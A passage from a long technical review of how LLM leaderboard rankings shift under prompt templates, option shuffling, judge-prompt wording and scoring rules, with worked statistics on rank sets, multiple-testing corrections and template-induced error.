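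The experiment also changes two things at once, because the judge scores a written answer and probability scoring doesn't use one. Part of the improvement may come from letting the model respond in the format the template specifies, and a simple program that looks for the chosen letter or number in the response might have done nearly as well as the judge. Hua and colleagues did not test this on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

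They also did not reorder the options. Selection bias can make a model write the wrong option, which a judge will correctly mark as wrong. Their results therefore apply much more to the findings about templates and labels than to those about option order.

### Judges are sensitive too

The wording of an LLM judge's prompt may matter too. Hua and colleagues changed the judge model but did not test paraphrases of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested one original prompt and four paraphrases for each kind of judgment. In the ranking experiment, one judge model rated answers from GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus on 100 samples per task, with results averaged over three separate rounds.

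| What the judge rated | Mean tau between judge prompts | Changes of leader (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from DailyDialog, with the MT-Bench prompt | 1.00 | 0 |
| Conversations from Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 1 |
| Persona-based conversations, with the MT-Bench prompt | 0.80 | 2 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 2 |
| Correctness of answers to SQuAD v2 questions | 0.18 | 3 |

Rewording the MT-Bench prompt, which asks for an overall rating from 1 to 10, never changed the order of the models on DailyDialog. With the correctness prompt, tau fell to 0.18, which means that about 41% of model pairs reversed between two wordings, close to the 50% expected from random orders. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o placed anywhere from 1st to 3rd and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from 1st to 4th.

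This is a problem for Hua and colleagues' argument, because rating correctness against a known answer is close to what their judge does. But the tasks differ in an important way, because Subasic and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5 that covers both accuracy and completeness. Two wordings can lead a judge to use different thresholds between a 4 and a 5, even when it consistently identifies the answer as correct. If the four models all answer most SQuAD questions correctly, such distinctions could decide much of the ranking.

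Unstable ratings also do not always produce unstable rankings. Across five judge models, agreement between ratings under different prompt wordings, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, averaged 0.47 for correctness and 0.28 for the MT-Bench prompt. Yet the MT-Bench rankings were far more stable, probably because the gaps between the models were larger or because a new wording raised or lowered all their ratings together. Agreement also varied by judge. For correctness, it was 0.20 with Qwen3-VL and 0.85 with gpt-oss-120B, which is close to the 0.89 that Subasic and colleagues found when they repeated an identical prompt.

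Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, reply directly to Hua and colleagues. They argue that if a judge is used to handle different phrasings, someone has to measure how much the judge's own verdicts depend on phrasing. They tested 25 judges on 880 items and gave each judge two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each prompt unchanged, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. The difference between the two rates of agreement is the effect of rewording.

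| Judge's task | Agreement lost through rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Say whether a statement is factually correct | 5.7 |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 |

These averages exclude judges that gave inconsistent results on more than 10% of a task's repeated prompts. When Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for similarity among judges from the same developer, only the first two losses were clearly above 2 points, which they had set as the smallest meaningful effect.

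The five-point scale accounts for much of the loss on coherence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. This fits the contrast between Subasic and colleagues' unstable correctness ratings and Hua and colleagues' stable yes-or-no matching, which gives the judge fewer possible verdicts to switch between.

Bellibatlu and colleagues counted changed verdicts and did not rank models. Their judges faced a harder decision than those of Hua and colleagues, because none of the tasks gave them a correct answer to compare with. For a rough estimate of the effect on rankings, suppose a new wording flips 6% of the verdicts on each model's answers, with gains and losses equally likely and the flips independent between two models. On a test of n questions, the gap between the models then shifts with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.06/n).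 This is 1.0 percentage point on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge and 3.5 points on 100 questions. A judge that is sensitive to wording is therefore a serious problem on a short test of models with close scores. On a long test, it does far less damage than a scoring rule that can lower one model's score from 90% to 25%.

### A corrected ranking or a different test

A new scoring rule can change the ranking of models without correcting it. If the old and new rules mark the same written responses and people agree with one of them, that rule gives the better ranking. If the new rule also changes what the model sees or has to do, both rankings may be accurate measures of different abilities.

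Cloze scoring falls into the second group because the model cannot compare the options. Asking for a free answer and having a judge match it to the correct one would change a multiple-choice test in a similar way, because the model could no longer recognize the answer among the options or reach it by elimination. If Falcon 40B overtook LLaMA 65B on such a test, the multiple-choice ranking could still be right, because producing an answer and choosing among four are different tasks.

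The comparison between symbol and hybrid scoring is harder to classify. Both use the same prompt, but the model doesn't write an answer that a person could grade. The two rules infer its answer from different probabilities, and neither rule is clearly correct.

Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice results are close to a correction, because the questions and visible options are the same under both scoring rules and people confirm that Gemma 2's written answers are right. Following a requested format is arguably a skill in its own right. A developer whose software accepts only a single letter has reason to prefer a model that reliably writes one, and HELM's rule rewards that. But this does not justify probability scoring, which can penalize Gemma 2 for following the template's instruction to begin with other words.

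NarrativeQA offers the cleanest comparison because both rules were applied to the same written responses. Switching to the judge raised rho from 0.59 to 0.87. The judge also agreed with people least on this benchmark, with a kappa of 0.67. But the three students agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.69, so even people would not agree on a single correct ranking if the models were close.

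## The case that reversals happen among models too close to separate

A leaderboard gives each model its own rank, even when the scores are too close to show which model is better. On the statistical view of rank reversals, the results usually support only a ranking of groups of models. If a small change to the benchmark swaps two models within a group, it doesn't contradict the original results, because they never showed that one was better than the other.

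On this view, published rankings are finer than the data allow, and perturbations mostly reorder models that the test could not separate. The second claim does not follow from the first. A perturbation keeps the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions cannot by itself cause a reversal, and a new prompt template could equally reverse the order of two models that the test had clearly separated.

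### Building a rank set

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares every pair of models on the same questions to find each model's rank set, the range of places it could hold. The paper numbers places from the bottom, but the example below uses the more common order, in which 1 is the best.

Suppose four models answer the same 1,000 questions. P scores 80.0%, Q 78.6%, R 76.0% and S 70.0%. For each pair, exactly one of the two models is right on 160 questions. The paired standard error then gives each lead a p-value, the chance of a lead at least that large if the two models were equally good.

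| Lead | Gap (points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P over Q | 1.4 | 1.26 | 0.134 |
| Q over R | 2.6 | 1.26 | 0.020 |
| P over R | 4.0 | 1.26 | 0.0007 |
| R over S | 6.0 | 1.25 | below 0.0001 |
| Q over S | 8.6 | 1.24 | below 0.0001 |
| P over S | 10.0 | 1.22 | below 0.0001 |

The next step corrects for the number of tests, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. Neuhof and Benjamini allow a 5% error rate for each model and split it evenly between the search for better models and the search for worse ones. With three rivals, each search has three tests. Holm's procedure, a standard correction, sorts their p-values and compares the smallest with 0.025/3 (0.0083), the next with 0.025/2 (0.0125) and the largest with 0.025. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

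P, Q and R are all clearly better than S. P's lead over R is also established, but Q's lead over R is not, because its p-value of 0.020 is above the corrected threshold of 0.0125. Without the correction, Q's lead would have counted as established.

The last step is to count. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, give the formula with 1 as the best place:

best possible place = 1 + number of models certainly better

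worst possible place = number of models − number of models certainly worse.

| Model | Certainly better | Certainly worse | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | none | R, S | 1 to 2 |
| Q | none | S | 1 to 3 |
| R | P | S | 2 to 3 |
| S | P, Q, R | none | 4 |

A perturbation that moved Q above P or below R would be consistent with the test's results, but one that swapped P with R, or S with any other model, would contradict them.

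"Certainly" means with 95% confidence for each model separately, so a long table has more than a 5% chance of containing at least one wrong rank set. Repeated checks raise the chance of error further. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and checked their rankings 200 times as results came in. In 30% to 51% of the runs, at least one rank set was wrong when the sets were designed for a single check at a 5% error rate.

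A simpler method is to draw new sets of questions at random from the existing ones and record each model's rank on each set, but it is less reliable when models tie. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, ranges from this method included the true ranks about 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them. The test-based ranges included the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases.

### How much order the data support

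*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is only about first place. It reports that, on data calibrated to the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the listed winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time. It also computes a set of possible winners by keeping every model that the data cannot rule out as the best. In the four-model example, that set would be P and Q. On the calibrated data, the sets that contain the true winner with at least 95% confidence held 8 to 35 models.

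The paper's "prompt resampling" almost certainly means trying new questions rather than new templates. The correction requires only "per-prompt scores", and the paper presents it as ready for leaderboard maintainers to adopt immediately. They already have a score for each question, but usually not for each of several templates. The result therefore supports the first claim, that rankings are too fine, but is not evidence about what a new template does.

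The low percentages also don't measure how much worse the chosen model is than the best one. A random pick among 35 nearly equal models would find the best one only 3% of the time, yet any of them would be almost as good.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, found that the top entries were similarly close on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks 5,000 times, these two came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry did in 26.4%. For both leaders, the range of places was 1 to 6.

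Sorting by score also inflates the winner's result, because a model near the top is more likely to have been lucky with the tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate this inflation at 0.9 points. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this estimate.

Each draw is limited to 268 tasks to deal with ties, which makes the scores about 1.4 times as noisy as on the full test. The added noise widens the ranges and can exaggerate how often close models swap. But the ranges cover only 80% of the draws, so they are narrower than 95% ranges would be.

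Xu and colleagues also sort the models into tiers. They go down the leaderboard and add models to a tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one place. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries, and on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined, several models share the top tier. Models in the same tier can still differ, however. In the four-model example, the ranges of P, Q and R all include second place, so this rule would put them in one tier even though P is certainly better than R.

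*What Comes Next?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for continuing stories, does not group models it can't separate into tiers, because failing to separate two models does not show that they are equal, and a chain of unresolved neighbors can connect two models that clearly differ. The benchmark ranks 32 combinations of models. The top two differ by 0.02 on totals of about 7.7, and the 95% interval for that difference includes zero, so there is little evidence about which is first. But 12 of the combinations use one of three large language models, and each of these 12 beats each of the other 20. All 240 of those differences hold after a correction for testing all 496 pairs.

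Small gaps between models on multiple-choice leaderboards can be uncertain. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In seven pairs, the two models scored within 2 points of each other. For six of those pairs, none of four statistical tests found a significant difference. The seventh had a p-value of 0.049 in one test and 0.054 in another, so the lead's significance depended on the choice of test.

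The data behind a leaderboard can sometimes separate the top model from the rest. Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their method to votes from LMArena, where people compare answers from two models. Among 45 models from 2025 or earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place alone. The next seven models had overlapping ranges between places 2 and 8, and the last five had ranges between 41 and 45. The ranges of the 32 models in between overlapped in an unbroken chain, so the data do not divide those models cleanly into groups.

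### Differences between subjects

How finely a test can order models also depends on the subject. Neuhof and Benjamini used MMLU results for 15 models, with 100 templates for each question. They averaged each model's results over the templates and built rank sets for each of the 57 subjects. In abstract algebra, the rank sets overlapped almost completely, and Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that the data can't separate any of the models. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into several distinct groups.

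Part of the difference may come from the length of the tests. MMLU has 390 test questions on macroeconomics and only 100 on abstract algebra, so the standard error in algebra is about twice as large for the same rate of disagreement between models. Averaging over 100 templates does little to reduce this error because the number of questions stays the same.

The ranges on short tests may still be too narrow. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual error bars, which assume that averages follow a normal distribution, greatly understate the uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Wider ranges wouldn't change the algebra result much, since those rank sets already cover nearly every place. They would matter more when a short test seems to separate its models.

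A model's place also varies between subjects, and adding more questions would not remove this variation. To describe it, Neuhof and Benjamini set aside ten subjects and used the other 47 to predict each model's range of places on a new subject. They sorted the lower ends of a model's 47 rank sets and took the 12th, then sorted the upper ends and took the 36th. The method guarantees only that such a range includes the model's true place on a new subject at least 45% of the time. Even with that modest target, the places of all the models except Llama-3-70B-Instruct varied considerably. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude in a related workshop paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, that anyone who wants to identify the best models on MMLU has to take this variation into account.

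### Crossings in the crowded middle

Experiments that change the prompt test the second claim more directly. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for the German public sector and examines how far its rankings depend on the prompt. Fifteen models summarized 850 European Union legal documents with three prompts. One was generic, one was the benchmark's usual prompt with a role and some context, and one asked for four specific sections modeled on the official summaries. (The paper gives the generic prompt as "Translate the following text", presumably a slip for "Summarize".) The overall score averages two measures of similarity to a reference summary and one of factual correctness.

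| Prompts compared | Tau | Reversed pairs (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic and usual | 0.695 | 16 |
| Usual and specific | 0.581 | 22 |
| Generic and specific | 0.771 | 12 |

The average tau is 0.683, so about one pair in six changed order. Individual models moved by up to seven places. Most of the reversals were in the middle of the ranking, and the groups at the top and bottom stayed apart under all three prompts.

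The models' scores were close enough to explain this pattern. The best and worst were 0.242 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so neighbors in the ranking were about 0.017 apart on average. Models in the middle were closer still, and Dalerci and colleagues note that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 could move one by several places. The typical model's score varied by 0.034 across the three prompts. Part of that variation cancels out when models are compared, because the average score rose from 0.673 with the generic prompt to 0.694 with the specific one.

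The prompts differed more than most perturbations do. The specific prompt described what the reference summaries look like, so it changed the task as well as the wording. The top and bottom groups still stayed apart, which is good evidence for the statistical view.

Dalerci and colleagues did not report, however, whether the pairs that swapped order had been statistically separable under the first prompt. In a separate analysis of all 39 models and all the summarization datasets, they found that only 18% of neighboring pairs were distinguishable; the figure for question answering was 5%. Many of the swaps were therefore probably between models that could not be separated, but a model that moves seven places also passes models that are not its neighbors, and those may have been separable.

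The models that keep their ranks do not always include the top ones. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight models and resampled the test prompts. Only the bottom two ranks were stable, with one model staying last in 99% of the resamples and another staying seventh in 86%.

Kostić and colleagues replaced words in MMLU with synonyms and found only a few clear swaps in rank. The models that swapped had been less than a point apart, which also fits the statistical view.

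### The error that more questions do not remove

Other reversals are too large for this explanation. Yi-6b, for example, fell below Llama2-13b-chat on all of MMLU when the answer symbols changed. A rank set would have put Yi-6b above the Llama model with confidence under one set of symbols, and below or level with it under another. Sclar and colleagues also found reversals this large, in which one model led significantly under one template and the other led significantly under a different template.

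Such reversals are possible because the standard error covers only the choice of questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the prompt as a second source of error. Applied to the gap between two models on N questions with T templates, the main parts of the formula are

variance of the gap = A/N + B/T + C/(N × T).

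A is the variance between questions. B is the variance in the gap when an evaluator changes the template for the whole test. C is the variance that arises because a template affects some questions differently from others. A longer test reduces the A and C terms but leaves B/T unchanged. Variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, which Romanou and colleagues treat as a separate component, also averages out with more questions.

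In the earlier example of two models on all of MMLU, exactly one model is right on a fifth of the questions, and the standard error of the gap is 0.38 points. Suppose that changing the template also shifts the gap with a standard deviation of 2 points, as it would if each model's score had a standard deviation of 2 points across templates and the two models' shifts correlated at 0.5. The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard error with one template is √(0.38² + 2²), or 2.04 points. Averaging over ten templates reduces the template part to 2/√10, or 0.63 points, and the total to 0.74.

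| Templates | Error from questions | Error from templates | Total | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored | 0.38 | | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.8 |

A 2-point lead looks secure when the calculation ignores templates, because it is more than five standard errors from zero. With template error included, the lead is less than one standard error from zero on one template and 2.7 standard errors from zero on ten. A test with ten times as many questions but only one template would still have a total error of 2.00 points. A rank set built from the questions alone is therefore correct only for the template the evaluator used, and is too narrow to describe how the models rank across reasonable templates.

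The 2 points are an assumption, and the real figure can be much smaller. Messing tested four prompt variants on MMLU and found average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Prompts, including their interactions with questions and models, accounted for 2.7% of the total variance, compared with about 80% for differences between questions. If templates shifted the gap by only half a point, the total error with one template would be 0.63 points.

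This result is less reassuring for a full benchmark because Messing used only 200 questions, which made the error from the questions large and the prompts' share small by comparison. On 14,042 questions, the same template effect would account for a larger share. Messing also kept the answer format and scoring method the same across variants, so the result does not cover new answer symbols or new scoring rules, two of the changes that reordered models most in other experiments. The largest source of error also depends on the test. On a safety benchmark marked by three LLM judges, Messing found that the choice of judge explained 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt less than 0.5%.

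In the four-model example, adding the assumed 2-point template effect to each gap's error changes the top of the ranking but not the bottom.

| Model | Score | Questions only | With error from one template | With error from ten templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80.0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Q | 78.6 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| R | 76.0 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| S | 70.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

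With one template, the test no longer separates P from R, because the standard error of P's 4-point lead rises from 1.26 to 2.36 points. S stays last because even R leads it by 6 points. If P led R by the same 4 points on average over ten templates, the standard error would fall to 1.41 points and the test would separate the two again.

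## Why the studies disagree and whether current models still change places

The studies perturb benchmarks in different ways, and their estimates of how far models change places vary just as much. The table lists the main results. Tau is usually lower than rho for the same two rankings, so the values in the last column are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Models | Questions | Perturbation | Scoring | Coefficient |
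|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 2024 | 11 | 300 | Shuffled options | Symbol | tau 0.56 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 2024 | 11 | 14,042 | New answer symbols | Symbol | tau 0.60 and 0.64 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 2024 | 11 | 14,042 | Subject name removed | Symbol | tau 0.96 |
| Mizrahi and colleagues, 2024 | 16 | Up to 100 per task | Paraphrased instructions (LMENTRY) | Written answers | W 0.27 to 0.54 |
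| Hua and colleagues, 2025 | 4 | GPQA Diamond | 12 templates | Option probabilities | rho 0.15 |
| Hua and colleagues, 2025 | 4 | GPQA Diamond | 12 templates | LLM judge | rho 0.50 |
| Lunardi and colleagues, 2025 | 34 | About 53,000 in six tests | Paraphrased questions | Multiple choice | tau above 0.9 |
| Kostić and colleagues, 2026 | 23 | 15,858 (MMLU) | Synonyms; new syntax | Exact match | tau 0.98; 0.99 |
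| Kostić and colleagues, 2026 | 23 | 1,000 (SQuAD) | Synonyms; new syntax | Word overlap | tau 0.93; 0.87 |
| Romanou and colleagues, 2026 | 6 | Several tests | Added line breaks, zero-shot | Written answers | rho 0.63 |
| Dalerci and colleagues, 2026 | 15 | 850 documents | Three summarization prompts | Similarity and correctness | tau 0.68 |

The studies differ in how much their models vary in ability, what they change about the benchmark, how many questions they use and how old their models are. Each difference could explain part of the disagreement.

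### The range of ability in the panel

Hua and colleagues published results for two panels of models, using the same templates and the same LLM judge for both. The first panel has four open models, and the second adds three stronger commercial ones. Adding those three models alone raises the average rho on GPQA Diamond from 0.50 to 0.90.

Adding the three models raises rho because the formula divides the sum of squared rank changes by K × (K² − 1), where K is the number of models. This divisor grows from 60 for four models to 336 for seven. If the three added models always take the first three places in the same order, the sum stays the same, because the four open models move down three places in every ranking. On GPQA Diamond the average sum is 4.95, so rho rises from 1 − 6 × 4.95/60 = 0.50 to 1 − 6 × 4.95/336 = 0.91, although the rankings of the four open models differ exactly as much as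 before.

| Benchmark | Four open models | Seven models, if the added three never move | Seven models, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The observed values are slightly lower than the calculated ones, presumably because the commercial models sometimes swap places too. The 0.50 is the relevant figure for choosing among the four open models on GPQA Diamond.

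When models differ widely in ability, their ranking can also survive very uneven drops in score. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) used ten prompts to test nine open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions and up to ten options each. The models wrote out their answers. One prompt told them to reply with only a single letter, but also to conclude with a sentence stating the best answer, and every model did unusually badly with it. If each model's lowest published score comes from that prompt, it lowered Llama-3.1 405B's score by about 3 points relative to its average and Mistral Large's by about 14. Only two of the 36 pairs of models changed order, for a tau of 0.89.

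Nalbandyan and colleagues also moved all the correct answers to each option position in turn. They report each model's lowest and highest accuracy but no rank coefficient. Llama-3.1 405B's lowest score, 70.5%, was above the highest score of any other model, 69.9%. In 25 of the 36 pairs of models, one model's lowest score is above the other's highest, so none of these arrangements can reverse their order. The next three models after Llama-3.1 405B (Llama-3.1 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen2 72B) have overlapping ranges. The ranges don't show whether these models change places, since two models may reach their extremes with different positions.

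The choice of models does not explain why Kostić and colleagues found a tau of 0.98 on MMLU while Alzahrani and colleagues found only 0.60 with new symbols. The eight strongest models in the Kostić study started within 6.1 points of each other, yet tau for these eight alone is still between 0.79 and 0.93, depending on how ties are counted. The 11 models in the Alzahrani study were spread over nearly 32 points, which should have made their order much harder to change.

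### The kind of perturbation

Alzahrani and colleagues' experiments are the best test of this explanation. They all used the same 11 models, the same 14,042 questions and symbol scoring. Tau was 0.46 when every correct answer was at A and 0.96 when the prompt left out the subject name. Changing only the kind of perturbation produced a range of tau values nearly as wide as the range between studies.

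Whether a perturbation reorders models depends on how unevenly it affects them. When Kostić and colleagues substituted synonyms, the scores of their strongest models fell by similar amounts, while changes that act on selection bias, such as new answer symbols, tend to affect models unevenly. *ABCD* reports another example from MMLU-Pro, where many models score highest with the original option order. Moving the correct answer lowers their accuracy considerably, especially for models that also exploit such cues on a test of nonsense questions.

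The distinction between selection bias and wording is a useful first guess about how much a change will reorder models, but it has clear exceptions. Rewording affects models less evenly when one new instruction applies to the whole test, as on LMENTRY, and padding reordered models even though it changes no option or label.

### The number of questions

The shuffle of 300 questions gave one of the lowest coefficients in the table, and chance could explain much of that low value if shuffling changes many individual results. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, measured how many results shuffling changes for eight reasoning models, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The questions came from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and have five options each. Two of the models are small and were trained to imitate the reasoning of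 DeepSeek-R1, and the other six are much stronger.

The table gives Ku's results on 1,037 questions from ten older tests. The last two columns follow from the published counts.

| Model | Original | Shuffled | Right only before | Right only after | Items changed | Changes per original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 3 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 98.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.7% | 0.5 |
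| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 5 | 6 | 1.1% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 14 | 11 | 2.4% | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 97.0 | 17 | 15 | 3.1% | 1.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.2 | 32 | 32 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 63.1 | 130 | 129 | 25.0% | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.5 | 150 | 158 | 29.7% | 0.7 |

Ku reports no rank coefficient, but the eight models keep the same order after the change, so Kendall's tau is 1. For every model, the correct answers gained and lost nearly cancel out. If a model's answers switch between right and wrong on a share c of n questions, and gains are as likely as losses, its score shifts by chance with a standard deviation of √(c/n).

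| Share of items changed | 300 questions | 1,037 questions | 14,042 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (the small models) | 3.0 points | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 6% (QwQ-32B) | 1.4 points | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.5% (GPT-5) | 0.4 points | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

The 27% is close to the 30% assumed earlier for Alzahrani and colleagues' shuffle. Using 27%, Yi-6b's fall of 8.3 points is 2.8 standard deviations, and the chance that at least one of 11 models moves that far is about 6%. Ku's small models are only a rough guide to that experiment, because they reason before answering and scored much higher than the models in it.

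Ku also ran the shuffle on a single test of 77 questions from April 2025. On that test, the 7B model went from two correct answers ahead of the 8B model to 12 behind. On the longer test, the 8B model led by about 6 points before and after the shuffle. The models and the procedure were the same, so the shorter test's length is the likely reason for the reversal.

Ku takes the balance of gains and losses as a sign that the small models answer partly at random and have no position bias, but a biased model could produce the same balance. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the options, a model that favors A gains when a correct answer moves to A and loses about as much when one moves away. Better evidence against position bias is that no model chose the five letters significantly unevenly. Ku did not run a control that repeated the test with the options in the same order, so the share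 of changes that shuffling caused is unknown. That share may be modest, since in a separate experiment the small models gave the same answer five times in a row on only 35% and 45% of the questions.

Adding questions removes only this kind of noise, so the number of questions cannot explain why models changed rank on the full MMLU test when the answer symbols were replaced with new ones.

### The generation of models

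Newer models can still change places, since several perturbations reordered the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models that Romanou and colleagues tested. Neither they nor Alzahrani and colleagues isolated the effect of model age, because neither group applied the same perturbations to both an older and a newer set of models.

Evidence on individual models shows progress. When Li and colleagues had eight models answer MMLU questions directly, each model's score differed by 1.6 to 15.3 points between the best and worst positions for the correct answer. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap to between 1.5 and 5.1 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 varied even less in its thinking mode, which generates longer reasoning. But size and reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.2 varied by 8.1 points when the prompt included five examples with reasoning, and by 20.8 points on a smaller Chinese version of the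 test.

Step-by-step reasoning gives less protection against noisy text. Romanou and colleagues found that it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.79 to 2.38 points when the text had typos, missing stop words and extra spaces.

The LSAT results may also overstate how stable frontier models are. GPT-5 changed on only five questions, but it had originally missed only 12, while the 7B model changed on 308 and had missed 449. Relative to the number of questions they originally missed, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ-32B changed more often than the two small models, and the top three changed somewhat less often. Most of the difference between GPT-5's 0.5% change rate and the 7B model's 30% therefore comes from how few questions were difficult for the strong models. On a harder test, the same models would probably change on many more questions.

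Li and colleagues, Nalbandyan and colleagues and Ku all reordered the answer options, but none of them published a rank coefficient. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave enough detail in *The Illusion of Readiness* to recover part of a ranking. They shuffled the options of 175 medical questions that require an image, once with the images and once without. Without the images, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each answered 66 questions correctly in the original order, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65. After the shuffle, Gemini had 58 correct answers, GPT-5 had 56 and o3 had 55. Gemini moved from last to first among the three, but it had trailed the other two by only one question before the shuffle.

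Two recent papers do compare rankings across prompts. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) ranks seven open models by a weighted score over four tests. Adding solved examples to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning reversed only one of the 21 pairs of models, two neighbors, for a rho of 0.96. With a plain zero-shot prompt, the two leading Gemma 4 models traded first place. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found far less agreement between rankings of nine models that answered directly, with solved examples, or with step-by-step reasoning at two levels of randomness. The accuracy rankings had an average rho of 0.49 over six tests and 0.24 on GPQA.

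Part of the contrast may come from averaging over four tests. The second paper's conditions also change more than the presentation, because a model that must answer at once does a different task from one that can reason first. In Ku's tests of current models, turning off GPT-5's thinking lowered its LSAT score from 98.8% to 95.5%. That would drop it from first place to fifth if the other models kept their thinking on, whereas shuffling the options did not change any model's rank.

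There is less evidence about tests in which models use tools. Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but did not change the prompts, so their results cannot show whether a new prompt template would reorder the entries.

### Smaller gaps at the top

A model that changes few answers can still lose its place if its rivals are close. On the LSAT questions, GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by three correct answers. The two models changed on 12 questions between them, so if the changes are independent, the gap shifts with a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5 questions. A shuffle would therefore reverse this pair about one time in five. The two small models changed on 567 questions, which gives a standard deviation of about 24, but they were 67 questions apart, so a shuffle would reverse them only about one time in 400.

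On the same assumptions, the five leading models had only about a 30% chance of keeping their order through one shuffle, so the fact that they did is partly luck. Ku's results with three prompts support this reading. One prompt was minimal, one assigned the role of an expert LSAT instructor and one allowed only a letter as the answer. The second and third prompts each reversed one of the 28 pairs of models compared with the minimal prompt, and the models in each reversed pair had been less than a point apart.

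Running the models again may be enough to reorder them. In the experiment with five answers per question, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed ahead of GPT-5 on the first answers, by 97.6% to 97.3%, and Kimi K2 Thinking rose from fifth place to third. GPT-5 scored 1.5 points lower than in the original run. That drop is surprising for a model that changed on only five questions after a shuffle, so the two runs may also have differed in some setting.

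These gaps are small because the test has become too easy for the leading models, and a harder test can widen them. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, separates two Qwen models by 18.7 points, while on MaScQA, another materials test, they score 94.8% and 94.9%. When FrontierMat's developers resampled its problems 10,000 times, GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the draws, and the two GPT-6 models stayed ahead of the other three in 94%. The resampling kept the prompts fixed, so it does not measure sensitivity to wording. But to reverse the two Qwen models, a new template would have to shift the gap between them by nearly 19 points on FrontierMat, compared with 0.2 points on MaScQA.

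## Which ranking a leaderboard should report

Suppose an evaluator tests two models with three prompt templates. Model A scores 70, 70 and 70, and model B scores 78, 74 and 52.

| Summary of the three scores | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 68 | A |
| Lowest | 70 | 52 | A |
| Highest | 70 | 78 | B |
| Median | 70 | 74 | B |

Which model should rank first depends on what the ranking is for. A company that writes one prompt and keeps it can use B with the first template and gain 8 points, but A is safer if customers write the prompts, because the company can't control the wording. Adding questions would not settle the order, because the disagreement doesn't come from sampling error.

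The ranking also depends on which templates are used. Without the third template, B would lead on all four summaries. With a fourth template on which A scored 70 and B scored 78, B's average would rise to 70.5 and overtake A's. An average therefore depends on how many of the templates resemble the one B handles badly.

### One fixed format

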